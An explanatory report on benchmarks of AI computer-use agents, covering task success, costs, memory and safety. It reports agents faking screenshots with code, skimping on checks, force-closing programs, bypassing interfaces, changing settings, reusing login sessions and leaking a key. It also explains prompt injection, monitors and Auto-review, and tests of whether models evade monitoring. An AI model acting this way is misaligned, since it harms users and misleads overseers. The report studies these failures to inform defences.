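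This depends on site owners being willing to build and maintain such tools. A shop that doesn't want customers to compare prices automatically has little reason to do so. Wu and colleagues note that most desktop programs have no general set of text commands, and that existing commands often cover only a few functions, such as importing and exporting files. An agent can do worse with incomplete tools than with none. With commands from CLI-Anything, an earlier system for generating them, the agent completed only 17.4% of tasks, and missing commands caused 98.7% of the failures.

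Agents also need a way to check their work. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use ANIS's commands for reading results, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. Some programs lack such commands. QGIS, for instance, lets an agent set the angle of a map symbol directly but has no equally direct command for reading it. In such cases, looking at the screen may be the easiest way to check.

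Some evidence exists only on the screen. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an emoji that a program draws incorrectly. The text in the file may be correct, so an agent has to look at the displayed emoji to find the fault. Matching colours and aligning objects can also require an agent to make a change, look at the result and adjust it.

### Tasks that need both

Li and colleagues collected 114 tasks that require both the screen and the command line. In some, the agent plays a computer game to find a bug, corrects the source code and plays again to check the fix. In the best runs, agents switched between the two a median of 16 times. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed using either one alone or both.

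| Route | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.8% | 33.3% | 35.1% |
| Command line only | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Screen only | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Agents limited to one route scored low largely because Li and colleagues chose tasks that need both routes and usually require the agent to submit screenshots as well as files. Screen-only runs also failed because the screenshots filled the model's context before the task ended. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary work needs both routes.

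Adding a second route made much less difference on earlier tests. It raised scores from 70.7% with the screen alone to 75.1% on MCPWorld, and from 40.1% to 43.3% on OSWorld-MCP. Many tasks in such tests don't need the screen, and on the original OSWorld, an agent that couldn't see the screen did about as well as one that could.

A model that has both routes available may still use them poorly. Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the WeaveBench tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% in Codex CLI and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model did much better in its own maker's harness, perhaps because it was more familiar with how those tools worked.

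It can be hard to tell from tool counts whether an agent is reading text, clicking or writing code. GPT-5.5 had a screenshot tool, but it took screenshots with a typed command more than twice as often as it used the tool. Going by tool names, 33.9% of its calls involved the screen. The true share was 62.9%, because many typed commands took screenshots or moved the mouse.

Code can also let an agent fake evidence that it should have obtained from the screen. Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failed runs from three leading models. In 17.6% of them, the main problem was that the agent had drawn an image with code and presented it as real output from a program. Its instructions forbade this and allowed it to skip any screenshot it couldn't take.

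In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents had a similar preference for code in professional work. Experts in 55 fields supplied the tasks, mostly from projects they had already completed. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents took few actions on screen and tried to do the work with scripts.

A script is a reasonable choice if it gives the same result, but agents sometimes use one when they need to look at the evidence. In one task, the agent had nine chest X-rays, each with two boxes that different readers had drawn around a suspected problem. It had to look at each X-ray and choose the better box. Opus 4.7 examined only a few images in detail, then made the remaining choices using the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. It submitted all the required files but scored only 33%.

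Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which more clicking alone wouldn't solve. They suggest that agents often write their own scripts because they lack the specialist knowledge to use the intended software. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks.

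*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes choosing between the screen and the command line a separate step. One model acts as a manager, which chooses the next small task and sends it to either a screen worker or a command-line worker. The worker starts with a fresh context containing the information for its task but not the full history of earlier work. An auditor then checks the result without changing it, and the manager uses the auditor's report to decide what to do next.

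With Qwen 3.7-Plus in every role, this method raised the share of WeaveBench tasks completed from 51.8% to 80.7%. Ma and colleagues measured both figures in their own Claude Code runs. The figures are not comparable with Li and colleagues' scores, because Ma's team gave the agent full administrator rights on the virtual computer.

The score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 2.8% to 8.3%. But the 2.8% is XLANG Lab's result for a set-up in which the model took one action at a time from screenshots, while Ma and colleagues let theirs use both routes. The extra access may explain part of the gain.

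These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right route, because the method also adds fresh contexts and independent checks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where all the work takes place on the command line, it still raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 69.7% to 77.2%, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from better organisation and checking. A clearer test would keep the manager and auditor but give a single worker both sets of tools.

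## Carrying long tasks to completion

The best agents can now complete most of the short tasks in the original OSWorld, but an expense claim or a visa application can take hours. On such long tasks, the agent has to use details it read hundreds of steps earlier, and one wrong field can make the result unusable. XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 to test agents on these tasks.

### How OSWorld 2.0 works

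The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original test. The times are approximate because two annotators gave a range for each task, such as two to five hours, and XLANG Lab combined the ranges. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks after studying the software and reading online discussions of how people use it. They were not allowed to lengthen a task by repeating one action or joining unrelated jobs, so later steps depend on earlier ones.

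The agent works on a virtual desktop with ordinary programs and 31 websites hosted by XLANG Lab, including sites for email, banking and team chat. Live websites change their layout and block automated visitors. On its own sites, XLANG Lab can give every agent the same inbox and account records, and a program can check what the agent changed.

In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working, for example because a new email or chat message arrives. In six tasks, which may overlap with those ten, the agent lacks something it needs and should ask the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts prepared for that task. In 43 tasks, the agent must work out where to find information that the instructions don't mention, such as an employee number on an old form.

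When the agent stops or reaches the 500-step limit, a checker compares the final state with the task's checkpoints, which average about 27 per task. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some checkpoints counting more than others.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In one task, a user asks the agent to claim the costs of attending the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 and giving a talk at Stanford. The reimbursement policy is open in a word processor. Browser tabs show the user's email, bank account and ExpenseFlow, the site for submitting claims. The table shows some of the 493 steps one agent took.

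| Step | What the agent did | Details involved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Read the policy | Account codes, such as 10120 for air fares, and rules on attachments |
| 10 | Opened the inbox | Receipts and tickets from several companies |
| 97 | Opened a receipt for three nights in San Diego | $1,230.62 |
| 102 | Opened a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park | $2,353.99 |
| 139 | Opened an earlier claim | Employee number and cost centre |
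| 249 | Filtered the bank records by travel | Two flights and two stays to match with the receipts |
| 274 | Ran a script to create three attachments | Screenshots of the evidence |
| 290 | Started the claim form | Name, cost centre, currency and type of claim |
| 492 | Submitted the claim | Five expense lines, an approver and the attachments |

The Menlo Park receipt lists $1,846.00 for the four nights, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total, so an agent can easily copy the wrong amount. An agent that entered $1,846.00 could still catch the mistake at step 249, because the bank charge would be higher.

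The employee number isn't in any of the emails. The user mentions that an earlier claim contains their personal details, and the agent has to remember this after more than a hundred steps of reading about flights and hotels. A new email may also arrive during the work and alter the claim, so an agent that has finished with the inbox needs to go back to it. If the documents contradict one another, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

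This agent's claim earned a partial score of 76%. The agent got the location for the daily allowance wrong and did not attach some of the images. ExpenseFlow still accepted the claim and gave it a report number, so the task looked successful in the final screenshot.

### Results in June 2026

XLANG Lab ran seven models with a limit of 500 steps. The table gives each model's best set-up.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt |
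|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The leading models scored 79 to 83% on the original OSWorld, but on the new test they typically did about half of a task's work and seldom finished it. The first three models in the table could take several actions per step. With one action per step, Opus 4.8's binary completion fell from 20.6% to 18.5%.

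GPT-5.5 passed about as many checkpoints as Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. The share of tasks it fully completed was about the same whether the step limit was 150, 300 or 500. In an analysis of its 108 runs, only one was seriously short of steps or time. In 90, it stopped before finishing the work or sufficiently checking the result.

Completion fell sharply on the longest tasks.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
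|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from only 17 tasks. A model that could complete 10% of such tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in six. The comparison also leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model in the study. The decline is clear enough, but these figures can't show that the longest tasks were impossible for every agent.

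Even on tasks of under 45 minutes, no model completed more than a quarter, so length is only part of the difficulty. Some tasks are hard because the screen changes faster than the agent can act. In a hotel-booking task, the agent has to close an advertisement that keeps moving, which a person can do easily.

### Why agents fail

According to XLANG Lab, most failures happened because agents lost track of instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked or submitted work without checking it properly, not because they couldn't click or write code. The mistakes an agent makes also depend on how much it relies on code or on clicking.

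The purchase-order task mentioned earlier shows why updates are difficult. One message from the manager makes an exception for a camera. A later one raises the spending limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. The agent has to apply the new rules and find any earlier decisions that are now wrong. If it applies the new rules only to the remaining rows, the finished form will follow two sets of rules.

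In one visa task, the agent needs to consult the user because the applicant must have $18,000 but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. One successful agent completed all nine questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. It then noticed that the replacement had the same account number and deposit date as the original and was in a hidden folder with a random name, so it asked the user about the replacement too.

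Some agents check only what is easy to measure. One agent, asked to black out the spiders in a 19-second game video, confirmed that the edited video had the right length and number of frames. But at one point it had covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left, and elsewhere it had covered too much of the background. It scored 69% on the task.

XLANG Lab found that every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined, even though the final result failed to match the requirements exactly in 84 to 95% of runs. More effort on repairs helps only if the agent notices the error and can find a different way to fix it. Depending on the model, 56 to 95% of runs included repeated attempts that produced too little new information.

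XLANG Lab also concludes that agents are weakest when they have to find or keep track of hidden information. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a summary by one of the test's partners, describes agents repeating earlier work or following outdated plans as a result. The average scores give this conclusion little support. Opus 4.7's partial score was 50.4% on tasks with unstated information and 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, both slightly above its overall average of 49.1%. It did worse on editing images, video and similar material (44.0%) and on following tutorials (43.2%). The evidence comes mainly from individual runs, which can show where an agent went wrong, but interpreting them depends more on the annotators' judgement.

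### How small errors add up

Small errors add up over the steps of a long task, as they do over a large set of images. Suppose a task has 300 steps, every step must be right and errors are independent. The chance of completing it is:

```text
chance of success = (reliability per step) ^ (number of steps)

99%   reliability:  0.99  ^ 300 = 0.05, or about 5%
99.9% reliability:  0.999 ^ 300 = 0.74, or about 74%
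```

Cutting the error rate from one step in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore makes success about 15 times as likely. The formula also roughly relates results on the two versions of OSWorld. On the newer version, Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps, with one action per step, and completed 13.9% of tasks, which implies a reliability of about 99.4% per step. At that rate, it would complete about 83% of 30-step tasks, close to the leading models' scores on the original test. This match may be a coincidence, since the newer tasks also demand different skills.

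In practice, an agent can undo many errors, such as a missed click. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5% without repairs to 74%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. Better checking can help as much as making ten times fewer mistakes.

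Other errors spread to later steps. If the agent misreads the account code for hotels, it may enter the wrong code on every hotel line, and each entry will look correct beside the others. To find the mistake, the agent has to reread the policy, because checking that it typed what it intended won't reveal it.

The OSWorld 2.0 scores also show that errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints in a task, it would almost never pass them all, but it completed about one task in five.

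### The cost of a completed task

Failed attempts cost money too, so the price of an attempt understates the price of a finished task. Dividing by the completion rate gives the average cost per completed task:

```text
Claude Opus 4.8:   $72.40 / 0.206 = $351
GPT-5.5:           $25.50 / 0.130 = $196
```

Opus 4.8 completes more tasks, but each completed task costs nearly 80% more. Opus 4.7 costs about $185 per completed task and MiniMax M3 only $52, although MiniMax M3 completes fewer than one task in 20.

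Because these figures are averages, spending $351 on a given task doesn't ensure that Opus 4.8 will complete it. If the agent always fails at that task, more attempts only add to the bill. The tasks it completes are also probably shorter than average, so a comparison with a person's wages for 1.6 hours is too favourable to the agent.

Users also have to find out which attempts succeeded. At a completion rate of 20.6%, one success takes an average of 4.9 attempts. If a person needs half an hour to check each attempt, checking adds about 2.4 hours, more than the median time for doing a task by hand. But an incomplete result can still be useful. Correcting the allowance and attachments in the expense claim would probably take much less time than preparing it from the beginning.

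### Newer scores

Scores have risen considerably since June. The research group Epoch AI charts binary completion, while many developers publish only the partial score. Steel.dev lists both scores when both are available.

| System | Binary completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic modified the tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own harness |
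| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Only tasks that work offline |

The results in the table can't be reliably ranked, because the runs used different tasks, harnesses and grading. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

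Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports more recent partial scores on the offline tasks of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score is about seven points higher than on the offline part of version 2.0, so part of the apparent progress may come from the change of version. Fable 5.2 still leads GPT-6 Astra by almost ten points on version 2.1. These partial scores don't show how many tasks Fable 5.2 finished.

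*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work described earlier. It did so at less than a third of the cost.

Developers have also worked on the weaknesses that XLANG Lab found. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of both. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits for a reply before making important decisions.

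### Long tasks on live websites

OSWorld 2.0's websites stay the same from run to run, while an agent on the live web also has to deal with broken pages and blocked access. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 long tasks across live sites. Many come from real browsing. The researchers recruited 248 people in the US and UK to label parts of their browser histories, and GPT-5.4 combined related parts into longer tasks. The researchers wrote 30 more tasks, and GPT-5.4 generated another 80 for people to review.

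Some tasks therefore consist of several loosely related errands. One requires the agent to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, the colour options for a cooking pot and a video about installing a dishwasher part. Others have a single goal, such as finding ten knee surgeons in New York, recording their details in a spreadsheet and leaving each surgeon's official page open. The tasks have an average of 6.1 requirements each, which a language model checks using the agent's screenshots and actions.

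The table shows binary completion by difficulty, and both scores for the full test.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks, binary | All tasks, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 42.6% |

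A task's difficulty depends on how many steps and websites it involves, and 109 of the 200 tasks are hard. The limit of 100 steps explains some of the failures. Opus 4.6 reached it on 39% of tasks, and completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. Qwen's model did not benefit in the same way. For Opus 4.6, a run of 100 steps took about half an hour and cost $2.50. The models date from early 2026, so their scores don't represent the current state of the art.

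The two leading models often failed differently. In six of its 12 runs with a score of zero, Opus 4.6 kept researching until it ran out of steps and never produced the document the user wanted. In four of its seven zero-score tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan, then stopped after a few steps or before using the browser.

Both models scored zero on tasks that required repeating the same work for 10 to 30 places. One task was to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, travel, accommodation and food at each. The agents got stuck collecting game schedules and didn't reach the later stages. Jang and colleagues suggest dividing such tasks among several agents.

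The models also found useful ways around problems on live sites. When a product page didn't load properly, GPT-5.4 searched the page's code for sizes and stock levels. Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for an older copy of a page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, when a site refused access. Archived information, such as a class schedule, may be out of date, so the agent should tell the user where it came from.

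### Keeping old screenshots and notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of material at once, known as its context, and screenshots fill it quickly. If each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, one for each of the 493 steps in the expense claim adds about 740,000 tokens, not counting text. Even if the screenshots fit, the agent has to find the few that matter.

A harness can reduce the load in several ways.

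| Method | What the agent keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove older screenshots | The latest images and a text record of earlier steps | Details that it saw but never wrote down |
| Summarise earlier work | A short account of progress so far | Exact numbers, exceptions and reasons for decisions |
| Keep notes | Facts that the agent chose to save | Anything that didn't seem important at the time |
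| Search the full history | Earlier messages and tool results | Details that the search doesn't find |

Suppose the harness keeps only the latest ten screenshots. When the agent starts the claim form at step 290, the policy from step 9 has long disappeared from its context. A summary might still say that it read the policy and found the account codes, but leave out the codes. Notes can preserve the exact values and where they came from:

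```text
Air fares:        account code 10120 (policy)
Daily allowance:  account code 10148 (policy)
Menlo Park:       4 nights, total $2,353.99 (receipt; matches bank)
Employee number:  00116802 (earlier claim)
To do:            check for new emails before submitting
```

XLANG Lab found that agents often kept such information only in their compressed reasoning and lost some of it before producing the final result. OpenAI notes a similar problem with compaction, its term for summarising a long session when the context is full. Each summary can leave out details that later summaries can't restore.

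For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that keeps notes from one context to the next. The model can also search earlier contexts for requirements and results that it left out of its notes. This should help with text, but a text search won't find a number that appeared only in a screenshot unless software has converted the number to text.

Files and open pages can also serve as memory. In the surgeon task, the spreadsheet records which surgeons the agent has checked, and the open tabs let it return to the evidence. In the expense task, the agent can reopen the policy to check a code. Returning to the source takes a few extra steps, but it is safer than relying on a vague summary. The agent can't do this with a notification that has disappeared, unless the message is still in the chat.

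Notes can also become outdated. In the purchase-order task, an agent might correctly record a hardware limit of $1,000, then keep using it after the manager raises the limit to $2,000. The agent needs to replace the old rule and reconsider every decision that depended on it. Recording the source and time of each rule makes this easier.

Newer models are better at finding details in a long context. In a test by OpenAI, the model has to retrieve the right passage from a long text that contains several similar ones. With texts of roughly 500,000 to one million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%. The test doesn't use screenshots, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can still read a small figure in a screenshot from 300 steps earlier.

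## Avoiding harm when the agent can act

An agent that submits forms, buys goods, deletes files or publishes posts can do damage before anyone sees its work. When an agent only reads, its user can check the answer before relying on it. If the agent in the pump example misreads a price, the user gets a list with one mistake, but if it orders 60 pumps instead of six, the shop charges the user's card. An agent can recover from a missed click by checking the next screenshot, but this helps less with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

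An agent can do even more harm in a browser where the user is logged in. When someone logs in to a site, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the user's own, so an agent in the same browser can do almost everything the user can. A task may need very little of this access, as the expense claim from OSWorld 2.0 shows.

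| Site | What the claim requires | What a logged-in browser may also allow |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reading receipts and new messages | Sending and deleting mail, resetting passwords on other sites |
| Bank | Reading card charges | Making payments |
| ExpenseFlow | Reading an earlier claim, submitting a new one | Changing or withdrawing other claims |

An agent can carelessly damage something while doing what the user asked. It can also cause harm because of prompt injection, in which someone places text or images in a page to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's.

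### Careless side effects

For some of its tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* has eight checks for damage that may not affect the task score. Four look for exposed passwords or keys, a disk left nearly full, damaged documents and unsafe programs left running. The other four look for weakened security settings, such as new administrator rights.

In one task, an agent had to push a project to GitLab, a site that hosts code. The agent did what the user asked, but it also published a secret key for an outside service, which was stored in the project's settings file. Deleting the file afterwards would not fix the problem, because a code repository keeps earlier versions, so the owner would have to cancel the key.

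In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway. The disk filled up, which can crash a system.

XLANG Lab gives examples from these checks but no failure rate. It does give counts for a related problem, how agents respond when something gets in their way. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 108 per model, in which each behaviour occurred. The last three rows are the most common types of bypass.

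| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted hidden data from a program or page | 16 | 14 |
| Bypassed the visible interface in any way | 27 | 45 |
| Changed system settings | 6 | 35 |
| Forced a program to close | 11 | 12 |
| Reused a login session to act outside the page | 7 | 5 |

When an unexpected prompt appeared in LibreOffice, an office suite, one agent repeatedly forced the program to close and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. On a real computer, that could have destroyed the user's unsaved work. XLANG Lab concludes that agents that get stuck tend to force their way through instead of stopping to ask.

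These counts don't measure how often agents caused harm. Extracting hidden data can be harmless, as when GPT-5.4 searched the code of a broken shop page for sizes and stock levels. Reusing a login session is more worrying, because a site may show its warnings and confirmation questions only in the visible interface.

### OpenAI's safety benchmark

OpenAI has an internal benchmark for this kind of misbehaviour. It apparently consists of computer-use tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to make agents misbehave. Lower scores are better.

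| Model | Score | Score with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Auto-review is a safeguard in Codex that can refuse an agent's proposed action. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 80% and GPT-6 Astra's by 25% (lower is better), so it seems to help most with a careless model. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores with and without Auto-review come from the same harness.

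OpenAI's announcement does not say how many tasks there are, what they involve or exactly what counts as a failure. If there were 170 tasks, for example, the drop from 2.4% to 1.8% would mean one fewer failure. The announcement also does not say whether the tasks include prompt injection, or which models' mistakes OpenAI used to choose them. Because OpenAI chose tasks that provoke misbehaviour, the scores probably overstate how often these agents misbehave in ordinary use.

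For the comparison with Anthropic's models, OpenAI used a simple harness without Auto-review or requests for confirmation, but each company's own safeguards and computer tools still differed. An outside group would need to repeat the test before readers could put much trust in the ranking. However, the gap between OpenAI's own two models is large, and a second test favoured the same model. In that test, the models were given difficult or impossible hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards, to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

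### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request and the contents of a page through the same input. Developers train models to treat page contents as information rather than instructions, but models sometimes follow instructions in the page anyway. An attacker can place these instructions without controlling the site, even one the user trusts, by posting a review, sending an email or buying an advert that the agent will read.

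Images can also contain instructions. An agent that works from screenshots reads any words in them, including those in a product photograph or an advert, and a filter that scans only the page's text will miss these. A text-only agent can't read words in a picture, but it may receive hidden text from the page code that a screenshot wouldn't show. An agent that uses both screenshots and page code is exposed to instructions in either.

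The damage depends on what the agent can do next. An agent that has no private information and no way to send anything can do little worse than return a false answer, but one with the user's email, bank and expense pages open could pass on their contents or act in the user's name.

Attacks have succeeded less often as defences have improved. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude that works in the Chrome browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, the company reported that an attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections, which it said was still a meaningful risk. The two tests used different attacks, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to better defences. Both tests predate the current models, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives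 no comparable rate.

Even a low attack success rate matters if an agent faces many attacks. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 succeeds.

Most pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user's risk is far lower than this. But an attacker can place the same text on thousands of pages and can succeed even if only a few agents follow it.

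### Protections and their costs

Limited permissions reduce the damage from both carelessness and prompt injection. For the expense claim, the agent could have read-only access to the bank account and to messages that contain receipts, and permission to create one new claim. It then couldn't make a payment, even if a page contained instructions to make one. But many sites offer only a full login, and someone has to predict which permissions the task will require. If the agent can read only messages that contain receipts, it will miss the new email that changes the claim.

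A separate account has a similar effect. The user can give the agent its own email address, a shopping account with a small spending limit or a virtual computer with none of the user's files on it. This protects the user's main accounts from the agent's mistakes, but the agent also loses access to useful information. For example, an agent with a new ExpenseFlow account could not look up the employee number in an earlier claim, so the user would have to supply it.

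Many agents ask for confirmation before a consequential action such as paying, sending or deleting. Asking before every action would be impractical on a task with hundreds of steps, and people who see too many requests soon approve them without reading. Asking only about major actions requires the agent to recognise which ones are major. Confirmation might not have prevented either accident in OSWorld 2.0. The user had asked for the code to go to GitLab, so they would probably have approved a request to push the project unless it mentioned the key. Scanning files for secrets before they leave the computer would be more reliable, and a limit on downloads would have protected the disk.

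A second model can review each action before it takes effect, as Auto-review does. This takes extra time and computing, and the reviewer will sometimes stop harmless actions. If it wrongly stops 1% of them, a task with 300 harmless actions will be interrupted needlessly three times on average. OpenAI also uses automatic monitors that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitors can pause a task, and the user may then have to review the action. In the API, the task stops instead. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

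Reviewers also have limits. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. But GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal from Auto-review, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible to complete otherwise. A reviewer that reads the same pages as the agent may be misled by the same injected instructions, so it is safer to combine review with firm limits on what the agent can do.

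### Permission from the website

A website may refuse an agent even if the user has authorized it. Sites can use a public file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but the file alone can't make them comply. They can also detect and block agents, or forbid them in the terms that customers accept when they open an account.

Amazon has tried all of these. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon updated its robots.txt file in August 2025 to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its main legal dispute is with Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon first tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer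 fraud because the assistant did not identify itself.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge distinguished the customer's permission to enter the logged-in pages, which Comet may have had, from Amazon's permission, which it didn't have, as PYMNTS explained in *Amazon Injunction Could Change the Future of Agentic Commerce*. The order never took effect, because the judge delayed it for a week and the appeals court then put it on hold.

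The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order on 4 August, for reasons set out in the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for that computer to carry out on Amazon's site. Since Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly, the court held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". It decided that Amazon's claims under this law and a similar Californian one were likely to fail.

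The ruling depends on how the assistant works, and the court said the result might differ for an agent that is more independent or whose developer's servers contact the website directly. That could matter for products such as ChatGPT agent, which works on a virtual computer instead of the user's own. The court also left open claims based on a site's terms of use. Perplexity still receives pictures of the customer's logged-in pages, whoever the law treats as accessing Amazon.

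The digital rights group EFF supports the ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Amazon argues that companies which offer to buy from other businesses should do so openly and respect a refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. If the assistant is a tool like a browser, the shop has little reason to choose which one a customer uses, but the comparison with delivery apps is stronger if the assistant is a separate service between the shop and the customer. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it has its own shopping assistant and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites.

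Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The August ruling concerned only the temporary order, so at that point no court had finally decided the case.

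Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

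Customers whose agents meet the block see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have accepted. If, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests, the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer may also be the one who breaks its terms. A blocked agent should therefore stop and tell the user, who can finish the purchase by hand or shop elsewhere. Trying another way in, as agents often did in OSWorld 2.0, could put the user's account at risk.

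## Writing test questions that text alone cannot answer

A score on an image research test means little if the agent could have answered without examining the pictures. The model may remember the answer or be able to infer it from the wording of the question. A single reverse image search may also identify the subject, and the agent can then find the rest with ordinary text search.

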